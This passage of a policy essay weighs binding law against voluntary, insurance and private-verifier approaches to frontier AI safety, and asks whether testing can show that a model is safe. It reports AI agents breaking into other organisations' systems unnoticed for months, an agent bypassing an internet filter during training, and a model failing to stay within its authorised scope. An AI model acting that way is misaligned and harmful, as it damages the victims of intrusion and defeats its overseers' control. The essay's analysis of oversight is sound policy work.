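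How much a precursor should change someone's mind depends on how likely it was even without a coming catastrophe. El Louadi argues that 60 years without self-improving machines should make people more sceptical, citing Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. By the same rule, incidents that do occur can raise someone's estimate of the risk. Suppose someone put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent before the incidents (all the numbers here are invented). She thinks such incidents were 90 per cent likely if a catastrophe is coming and 60 per cent likely if it isn't, because careless security would also cause them. Her estimate should rise to about 7 per cent. If she thought they were only 10 per cent likely when no catastrophe is coming, it should rise to about 32 per cent. People who agree on every detail of the Hugging Face case can therefore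 draw very different conclusions from it.

Most of the disclosures came between July and October, but Google's break-ins happened in May and the Medicare breach in June. OpenAI's announcement prompted companies to check old records, where they found many of the cases. The disclosures therefore show that agents can break into real systems without anyone noticing for months, but not that incidents were becoming more frequent. These delays weaken any argument based on a lack of known incidents, including El Louadi's, because hardly anybody had searched the records in this way by November 2025.

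OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agreed but thought it "might be the last one we get". The agents in that incident were fairly easy to study because they wrote tens of thousands of messages about what they were doing. Later systems may not leave such a record. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, says oversight is already getting harder as models become more powerful (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

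## The case for binding law, from safety duties to bans

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised at some point to stop development if they could not keep their AI safe. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes the promises. In 2026, models from all three companies broke into other organisations' systems. No court or agency could enforce the promises, so many people who worry about AI, whether about wrongful arrests or extinction, want legislatures to turn such promises into legal duties.

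### What a statute can do that a promise can't

A law can force companies to disclose safety incidents. Google did not disclose its model's May 2026 break-ins until September. Under California's SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. These deadlines help only if the law's definition of an incident covers what happened.

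A statute can also protect employees who speak up by voiding agreements that silence them, like those alleged at OpenAI, and by giving them a right to sue over retaliation. A company can promise not to use such agreements, but it can later withdraw that promise.

Liability is another matter that only the law can settle. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital may not know whether to sue the developer or the business running the agent, and a court may find that neither is at fault. Two bills in Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let victims of such hacking sue developers and operators, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

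Above all, a statute can bind every competitor at once and punish those who disobey.

### Two companies and one safety test

Suppose companies A and B must each decide whether to spend three months testing a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. If only one skips the test, it reaches customers first. If both skip it, neither gains a lead, and failures in their products drive some customers away. The table gives invented yearly profits for each company, in billions of dollars.

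| | B tests | B skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 0, B: 4 |
| **A skips the test** | A: 4, B: 0 | A: 1, B: 1 |

A makes $1 billion more by skipping tests, whether B tests ($4 billion instead of $3 billion) or skips ($1 billion instead of nothing). B is in the same position, so both skip and make $1 billion each, though they would have made $3 billion each if both had tested. The table leaves out harm to people who are not customers of either company.

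A fine changes these numbers, while a promise to test does not. Suppose a company that skips the test pays an average of $2 billion in fines, counting the times it isn't caught. A now makes $2 billion by skipping if B tests, and loses $1 billion by skipping if B skips too. Testing is the better choice in both cases. Any average fine above $1 billion would have this effect, because each company gains $1 billion by skipping. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the fine itself has to exceed $2 billion.

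Company leaders may care about more than profit. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. A leader who means this would assign a value below 3, perhaps 2, to skipping tests while the other company runs them. Each company would then prefer to test as long as the other did, but would still skip if it expected the other to skip. A law would still help, mainly by assuring each company that the other would test, and a smaller fine would be enough. But a chief executive who expects other companies to continue gives up nothing by offering to stop if they all do.

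### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version without that commitment.

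In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that its thresholds for dangerous capabilities had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The second reason was that governments had acted slowly and were concentrating on competitiveness and growth. The third was that no company could provide some of the later safeguards alone. A RAND report that Anthropic cites describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

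Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while its competitors carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could become less safe. The companies in the two-company example want profit, whereas Anthropic presents its choice as better for everyone. But continuing also earns Anthropic more money than pausing, and an outsider cannot tell how much each motive mattered. Anthropic also says that this situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the pledge in anticipation of a conflict between safety and competition.

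Anthropic kept some conditional commitments. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will match them, delaying development if necessary. It will also publish regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some circumstances.

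People disagree about how firm the old pledge was. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, a critic says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. His only recourse was to complain. If the same words had been in a statute, Anthropic would have needed a legislature's agreement to remove them.

The episode is good evidence that a company will not restrict itself indefinitely while its rivals remain unrestricted. A law could address two of Anthropic's three reasons, because it would provide the missing government action and could make safeguards compulsory for every company. It would not make the thresholds less ambiguous, and a regulator applying them would have to rely on the same inconclusive tests.

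### What the states have enacted

American state laws on frontier models go back to SB 1047, a failed California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, keep the ability to shut the model down and pay for a yearly independent audit. Both houses passed the bill by large majorities. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings. He thought it could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models.

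Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed a similar pattern.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and review it yearly; publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent; protect whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
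| New York RAISE Act | Large developers, similarly defined | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, similarly defined | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, incident reports | Enforcement by the state | Awaiting the governor's signature in mid-2026 |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* described SB 315 as awaiting signature, but by late July congressional staff were counting it as a state law.

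These laws mostly require disclosure. Under SB 53, a company that publishes an honest framework and follows it may still release a model that outsiders consider dangerous. But disclosure can change behaviour, because once a company has published its rules, it makes a false statement if it claims to follow them while breaking them. The state laws also draw on voluntary policies. Anthropic points out that California and New York now require the kind of framework that it and its competitors first wrote by choice.

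### The federal proposals of 2026

Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026. The most detailed proposal was the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called it the strongest federal proposal so far. The bill reuses the core of a 269-page draft that the two released in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes that draft.

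The bill's duties would increase with the size of the developer, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on it and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million would also have to publish and follow a safety framework and have an independent audit every year. Those that had spent at least $10 billion and had revenue above $5 billion would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation and let it see unredacted records at any time.

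The verification organisation would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), treats the risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it, taking account of the probability and size of both. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate such probabilities reliably. A developer that expected its model to cure several diseases could also use this definition to justify a considerable risk.

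The bill's strongest power is an emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could issue one if the model posed an imminent risk of a single incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order.

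The Hugging Face break-in shows how these powers might work. OpenAI would probably have had to report it, because the bill counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. An emergency order would have been much harder to justify, because nothing suggested that 50 people were about to die or that the damage would approach $1 billion. The order is designed for a later and worse stage of a disaster, when it may be less useful.

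The ordinary penalties look small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million a day for each violation, or $365 million a year. In the two-company example each company gained $1 billion a year by skipping the test, so it would skip and pay the fine, unless prosecutors could show three or more separate violations. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, or $3.65 billion a year, and wilful defiance would be a crime. (The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill, would set fines of up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*.)

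Anthropic wrote a competing draft. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the company was showing it to members of Congress by October. The draft uses the same thresholds for blocking a model, 50 people and $1 billion, but the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To halt a model, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. No other federal agency could suspend one. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

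It also seems narrower than what Anthropic had proposed in June. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) listed a fourth danger, automated research that speeds up the other three. One option in the framework would have let an agency seek to stop a company from releasing further models if the company had skipped its evaluation or hired an unqualified evaluator. Either failure would be much easier to prove than an imminent catastrophe. However, the framework's reporting rules were weaker than the FRONTIER Act's, because they counted loss of control as an incident only if it caused death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in would have qualified, if at all, under a separate clause about models that deceive their developers.

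The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, was still an outline, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released on 19 November while asking experts for comments. (Senator Mark Warner has used the same name for a different plan, on testing and verifying AI models.) According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), it would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. It would let states pass stronger rules, whereas the other two proposals would override some state laws. Until the sponsors publish the bill's text, it is unclear how dangerous a model would have to be before the government could stop it.

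### Banning superintelligence

Under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, a developer may carry on until the government shows that a model is about to cause a catastrophe. A ban on superintelligence would remove that burden of proof, because nobody would have to find out whether people can control a system that nobody builds. This is the best reason to think that legislation alone could protect people from the most extreme risk, since a ban would not depend on a science of testing that may never be developed.

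On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy a superintelligent system. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and set up a model review process. Individuals who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty". Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that it was unclear how much support the bill would get.

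The ban still depends on how superintelligence is defined. The summary covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Crowell & Moring list other criteria in the bill, including the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured computer systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. OpenAI's agents entered secured systems in July, and Anthropic says Claude leads a quarter of its AI research. If any one criterion is enough, the bill would prohibit models that people already use. If a system has to meet several, its developer can argue that it fails one, and the agency will need a test to settle the dispute. Under the ban, the agency would have to decide whether a system is superintelligent instead of whether it is safe, which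 may be easier but still requires evidence about what the system can do.

Legislators could avoid most of this by banning training runs above a certain size. An inspector can estimate the number of operations from the chips and how long they run, without testing the finished model. But Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies here, because smaller models can also be dangerous. The limit would also have to fall as methods improved. If developers halved the computing needed for a given ability every year (a hypothetical rate), a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it.

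A new data centre with tens of thousands of chips is hard to hide, so an agency with the right to inspect it could probably find a very large training run. It would have more trouble noticing a company that gradually improved an existing model or split the work among several sites. The developer might not realise that it had broken the law, given that OpenAI missed weeks of warnings about its own agents. Prison sentences deter only people who know they are breaking the law, and they don't help once an uncontrollable system exists. According to the summary, the new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which assumes that people could still destroy it.

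If the pause ends when the agency has a process for reviewing models, officials will also have to decide which systems below the line are safe enough to release. Only a permanent halt to advanced AI would avoid that decision, but it would also prevent any benefits those systems could have brought to medicine or science.

Finally, an American law does not bind developers in China. Sanders and Casar recognise this and would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls. But the table of two companies also applies to two countries, and no legislature has authority over both to impose the fine. The United States can offer a treaty or restrict chip sales, but the other government can refuse the treaty and make its own chips. An American ban could still delay development, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would all have to obey it. The length of the delay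 would depend on how far behind their foreign competitors were and whether those competitors' governments also agreed to stop.

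## The case for other means, in place of law or beside it

People who doubt that legislation can make AI safe disagree about the alternative. Some think new statutes are unnecessary or harmful, because legislators write them before anyone understands the technology. Others want statutes but expect engineers, insurers, standards bodies and private inspectors to do much of the work of making AI safe.

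### The man with the red flag

In the late nineteenth century, laws in Europe and the United States required a man with a red flag to walk in front of motor cars. Bronwyn Howell retells the story as a warning about AI in *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank.

She argues that the officials of the time knew a great deal about runaway horses and little about engines. They treated the car like a horse, kept it to walking pace and warned bystanders that it was coming. But a trained driver has more control over a car than a handler has over a frightened horse. The rule took away the car's main advantage, its speed. It also gave people a false sense of security and no reason to learn how to behave near fast traffic, which they needed to know once legislators relaxed the rule.

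Howell suspects that American and European regulators are repeating the mistake with AI by borrowing methods from other technologies and assuming they can already list and measure the risks. She doesn't identify an AI rule that has failed in this way. Her argument is strongest against laws that dictate a system's design. It is weaker against a duty to report serious incidents, because legislators can impose that duty without predicting exactly what will go wrong.

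Officials can guess badly. In *From Ethics to Law*, the law professor Simon Chesterman (2023) recounts that a British Royal Commission studied the dangers of motor cars in 1906 and thought the main one was dust. Transport now produces about a quarter of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, and governments are struggling to reduce them. Howell also mentions these emissions as a danger that early regulators missed.

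But the same example also shows the risk of waiting. Chesterman uses it to illustrate a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify slowing it down. By the time they know enough, controlling it is slow and expensive. Howell, who warns about acting too early, says little about this risk.

### The White House Accord

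President Trump prefers to let AI companies police themselves, and he describes AI development as a race against China. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said on 29 September 2026, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. That day he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

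The one-page accord has four layers of oversight:

- Controls during training and deployment, to monitor what a model can do and keep it from entering other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them.
- An independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

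Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The signatories agreed that turning the four steps into law might eventually make sense. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor and no single method of testing. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards.

The accord addresses what went wrong at OpenAI. A team with the second layer's job might have acted on the warnings the company missed before the Hugging Face break-in. The accord's main weakness is that companies cannot easily tell whether their rivals are keeping their word, because each auditor reports to the board of the company it audits. In the earlier example of two companies deciding whether to skip a safety test, a promise helps only if each believes the other will keep it.

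### Companies that paused without a statute

The best evidence for voluntary action comes from the same summer and autumn. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Its largest planned training run of that kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

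On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training bypassed an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and running of its most capable models with tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

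No statute required these decisions, and delaying a product while rivals keep working is expensive. The decisions are good evidence against the view that companies will always put speed first. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest example, because OpenAI acted on a test result before releasing the model.

But all the pauses came after break-ins at other organisations, when members of Congress were already proposing emergency powers to halt dangerous models. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, since few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions. We can therefore infer little from the pauses about what a company would do before its first serious accident, or when the danger fell entirely on outsiders. OpenAI decided for itself when to resume, and by 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

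Chesterman observes that an industry may regulate itself for fear that the state will otherwise do so more harshly. If that was part of OpenAI's motive, its restraint depended on the prospect of legislation. An administration that ruled out new laws would then make voluntary action less likely too.

### Law as one tool among several

Chesterman himself thinks people often overstate the need for new rules. Governments, companies and conferences have published many lists of principles for AI, and since 2018 nearly all have included the same six: human control, transparency, safety, accountability, non-discrimination and privacy. He points out that accountability, non-discrimination and privacy mostly amount to demands that companies obey existing laws. An employer who illegally rejects women, for example, is breaking existing law even if software made the choice. He sees the most need for new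 rules on human control and transparency.

He also sees some value in what British officials once called "masterly inactivity", in which a government watches a market closely and helps industry develop standards before it legislates. He says this can give a government time to develop a strategy but is not itself a strategy. In the meantime, judges will still decide cases, and they can act only after something has gone wrong.

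In *We, the Robots?*, a book on regulating AI, Chesterman argues that states must take primary responsibility because regulation needs public authority behind it. But AI systems are too fast, autonomous and opaque for any one state to regulate alone, and China and the United States, which have the most influence over global rules, are among the least willing to accept them. He expects technology companies to set many of the standards, and thinks these will work best if publicly accountable institutions, such as legislatures, endorse them.

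In 2023 Chesterman thought it would be excessive to stop well short of general AI, which seemed far beyond existing systems. He added that measures such as a kill switch should become mandatory if the path to general AI became clearer. Some forecasters now expect general AI before 2030, so by his test it may be time to make such measures mandatory.

Bengio and colleagues want new rules and technical research together, because if a legislature orders developers to keep control of their models and nobody knows how to do that reliably, developers can only stop work or break the law. Research can also improve a product without a law, as it did with the biased hospital algorithm, but in that case the manufacturer was willing to cooperate. Something other than research has to make reluctant companies adopt a safer design.

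### Policies, standards and insurance

A published safety policy puts a company's reputation at stake. If managers ignore it, employees can object and customers can switch to a competitor. But the company can rewrite the policy, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

Technical standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) influence companies mainly through other people's decisions. A hospital can refuse to buy software without a certificate, and a court can compare a developer's conduct with the standard when deciding whether it was careless. But a certificate is only as reliable as the test behind it. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose that bodies checking AI systems should admit when no reliable method exists for answering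 a question.

Insurance turns a possible future loss into a bill that a company pays now. If a business has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $200 million in damage with an AI agent, an insurer would need about $2 million a year to cover the expected loss. Safeguards that halved the chance could cut the premium by $1 million a year, so the business would gain from any that cost less than that. Chesterman favours making insurance compulsory for ordinary AI risks, which would require a law.

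The insurer has to be able to estimate the chance of a claim, though. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, describes how US courts became so unpredictable in the 1980s that makers of vaccines, aeroplanes and sports equipment struggled to afford insurance or could not get it at all. Insurers have even less experience of claims against frontier models, and no insurer could pay for a catastrophe whose damages exceeded its assets.

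### Private regulators with public licences

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, thinks private organisations should do most of the regulating. Under his plan, a legislature would create a commission to license several of them, and each would write its own safety standards. A developer could choose to join one, meet its standards and undergo a yearly audit. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of its model could not sue the developer in tort, the branch of law that compensates people for wrongful injuries.

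A developer would lose the protection by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and the private regulator could withdraw it if the developer broke the rules. The protection also wouldn't cover harm from a developer's own use of a model, so if OpenAI had belonged to such a scheme in July, Hugging Face could still have sued it over the break-in.

Ball compares AI with the telephone. People swindled by phone cannot sue the phone company. Without similar protection for AI developers, he argues, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would write the first rules for it, and lawyers would pursue the richest company instead of the most culpable one. He also thinks private regulators could adapt faster than a government agency, partly by using AI to monitor developers, and that competition between regulators would show which methods work.

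The telephone comparison is weakened by the fact that an AI developer can train a model to refuse many harmful requests, whereas a phone company cannot easily block fraudulent calls. Ball would leave such training to the private regulator's standards. If those standards were poor, a victim would have no claim against a developer that had been careless but not grossly negligent.

The plan also relies on the threat of lawsuits to persuade developers to join. Suppose certification costs $20 million a year. A developer would join if it expected to pay $30 million a year in misuse cases, but not if it expected to pay $5 million. If courts usually sided with developers, few would join the voluntary scheme.

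### What California enacted

California adopted part of this idea on 9 September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Under SB 813, the state can designate "independent verification organisations" that show expertise in assessing AI risks. Both designation and the audits are voluntary. From 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register with the state first.

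The reward for developers is much smaller than the one Ball proposed. If someone sues over harm from a model, the company's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Courts have yet to decide what that means. A careful company might pay for an audit in the hope of impressing a judge, but audits are optional, so careless companies can skip them.

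OpenAI supported both bills. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to speed up the work and open the register in 2027. He also asked for advice on placing verifiers inside frontier companies and on a kill switch that the government could verify.

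Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July, will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Connecticut's approach is closer to Ball's plan, with a pilot scheme of up to five verifiers whose approval can help a company defend itself in court.

### Verifiers that compete to be lenient

If developers choose and pay their verifiers, a strict verifier may lose customers to a lenient one. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on ratings that hid the risk of the underlying mortgages. Delegated aircraft certification, in which manufacturers check some of their own work for the regulator, raises a similar worry.

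As a safeguard, Ball would let the commission revoke the licence of a verifier that ignored a developer's failings. Every developer the verifier had certified would then lose legal protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid verifiers with a reputation for leniency. But the commission might not discover the problem until somebody had been harmed, and it might hesitate to revoke the licence if most of the industry used the same verifier.

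Kalkar and colleagues would stop developers from choosing their verifiers. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and a separate administrator would assign and pay the verifiers. The American board that oversees company auditors already collects fees in this way. Ball wants developers to choose because competition encourages better methods, but competition improves quality only if customers want quality and can recognise it. A developer may prefer an easy pass, and the public cannot see how thorough the test was. Assignment therefore seems safer for audits of catastrophic risk, even if it slows the search for better methods. Kalkar and colleagues belong to organisations concerned with AI evaluation, which might benefit from such a fund, but the credit-rating example supports their proposal.

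Other safeguards deal with conflicts of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of such conflicts, limits on selling other services to audited companies, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditor and developer. AB 1405 includes a version of the waiting period, under which auditors may not assign anyone who was responsible for the matter under audit at the company within the previous 12 months.

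The small number of frontier developers makes it harder for auditors to be independent. An auditor with five equal clients gets 20 per cent of its income from each, above the 10 and 15 per cent thresholds that *Frontier AI Auditing* considers difficult to meet in this industry. The experts also come from a small circle, and even if a fund assigned the verifiers, many would still share friends, former employers and ideas about risk with the people they assess.

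A common fund also needs a legislature to make companies pay. Meta finances its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts, through a trust that started with $130 million for six years. Meta cannot take that money back, but the board depends on the company for more once that is spent.

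## Whether tests can show a regulator that a system is safe

Licensed verifiers, insurers and government agencies need a way to tell a safe AI system from an unsafe one. Most proposals for AI law assume that they can do this by testing the system, as regulators do with cars and drugs. *Beyond Benchmarks*, by computer scientists and legal scholars at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, makes the strongest technical case that they can't. The objection would hold even if regulators had unlimited money and companies were honest, because it concerns the limits of what anyone can learn from a test.

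### From a crash test to a talking toy

The argument has four steps:

1. A regulator tests a product in a few situations to learn how it will behave in the many situations she can't test.
2. To get from one to the other, she needs a causal theory, meaning an account of what determines the outcome.
3. Nobody has such a theory for deep learning, the technique behind chatbots and other recent AI.
4. So a good score on a benchmark, however large, cannot assure her that the system will be safe in use.

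Crash testers can use physics to infer that a car that passes at one speed should also be safe at lower speeds. In drug trials, biology gives researchers reason to think that the right dose depends on body weight, so they recruit patients of different weights and expect later patients to respond like trial patients of similar weight.

Training a deep learning model adjusts billions of numbers inside it until its output fits the data. Developers don't specify which features the model should use, so it can use any pattern that improves the fit, including accidental ones. One model tended to answer "yes" to every question containing the words "Do you see a". Another labeled any text containing the word "cat" as contradicting the statement paired with it.

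The Jerusalem researchers imagine a regulator testing a children's talking toy with six requests, three of them dangerous. By accident, all the dangerous requests contain the word "help" and none of the safe ones do. A toy that refuses any request containing "help" would handle all six correctly, but it might obey a child who said "provide instructions for building a bomb". A longer list would probably expose this rule, but the regulator still wouldn't know what other accidental rules the toy had learned.

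The third step is mostly right. Researchers have used mathematical proof to study the safety of small neural networks that keep unmanned aircraft from colliding (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*). But such methods quickly become too complex for larger models. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, even proving that a language model always starts a sentence with a capital letter belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method. That result concerns the hardest cases, so a useful proof about a particular model may still be possible, but a regulator can't count on getting one.

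### What drug trials supply instead of a theory

The second step is weaker because, for many drugs, most of the evidence comes from the trial itself rather than from a causal theory. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. The Jerusalem researchers accept that drugs sometimes have side effects nobody can explain, but they think regulators still rely on the best causal theory available.

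A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to receive a drug or not. The two groups are then alike on average in everything else, so a large difference in outcomes is probably due to the drug. The patients roughly resemble the people who will take the drug later, and the pill in the pharmacy is chemically the same as the pill in the trial. The researchers can also measure something that matters in itself, such as how many patients die. They don't need to know how the drug works, though they do assume that one human body works much like another.

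Researchers can run randomised trials of AI too. In one trial with 153 laboratory novices, they gave some of the participants AI models. But Anthropic complained that more powerful models are available by the time such a trial finishes. The other features of a drug trial are harder to reproduce.

Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, explain why chatbots are harder to test than older software that makes one kind of prediction, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. An evaluator of the older software knows what it is for and what information it will receive. She can compare its predictions with what borrowers did, and a second evaluator with the same data should get the same result. But a general-purpose model may write children's stories, legal documents and computer code. Benchmarks for such models often consist of multiple-choice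 questions about general abilities, which may have little to do with any of these jobs. A business can also retrain the model or give it new instructions, after which it may behave differently even on a similar task.

Wang and colleagues cite California's vetoed SB 1047 as an example of a law that ran into this problem. Developers would have had to assess, before release, whether a model was "reasonably capable" of causing critical harm, even though much of the harm would depend on what other people did with it. Wang and colleagues would rather regulate particular uses, which would make testing easier. A regulator could take a random sample of the questions that patients send to a hospital's appointment chatbot and have nurses mark the answers. The regulator would not need a theory of how the model works, just as a pollster can estimate an election result without a theory of how voters think.

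*Beyond Benchmarks* replies that developers keep changing a model until it passes, so its score may reflect the peculiarities of the test, even when the questions are secret. However, the regulator could draw a fresh sample for each test. This would cost more but remove most of the problem. The argument is therefore too strong for a narrow product with a stable group of users, because sampling can show how often the product makes ordinary mistakes.

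Regulating uses would not cover everything, though. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were still in testing and had no customers. Wang and colleagues accept regulating the models themselves when a risk is severe and plausible and regulating uses is impractical, but sampling helps least in those cases.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a tester runs a system 3,000 times and it never fails. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. The tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. After *N* trials without a failure, the limit at the same confidence level is about 3 divided by *N*. The last column of the table shows how many failures this limit would still allow if people used the system a billion times a day.

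| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures allowed per day |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The last column gives upper limits, and the true number could be zero. A million failures a day would hardly matter if they were clumsy sentences, but would be a disaster if they were answers that encouraged suicide.

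Three billion trials need not be expensive to run, since at a tenth of a cent each they would cost $3 million. Judging the results is harder, because a person who spent one second on each would need 95 years without a break. A developer could have another AI model judge them, but if that model missed half of the failures, the highest plausible failure rate would double.

The calculation also holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. A tester learns little more from three thousand rewordings of one question than from the original question. The agents in the Hugging Face case used a message board to share what they found, so a trick that one agent discovered could lead hundreds of others to fail at nearly the same time.

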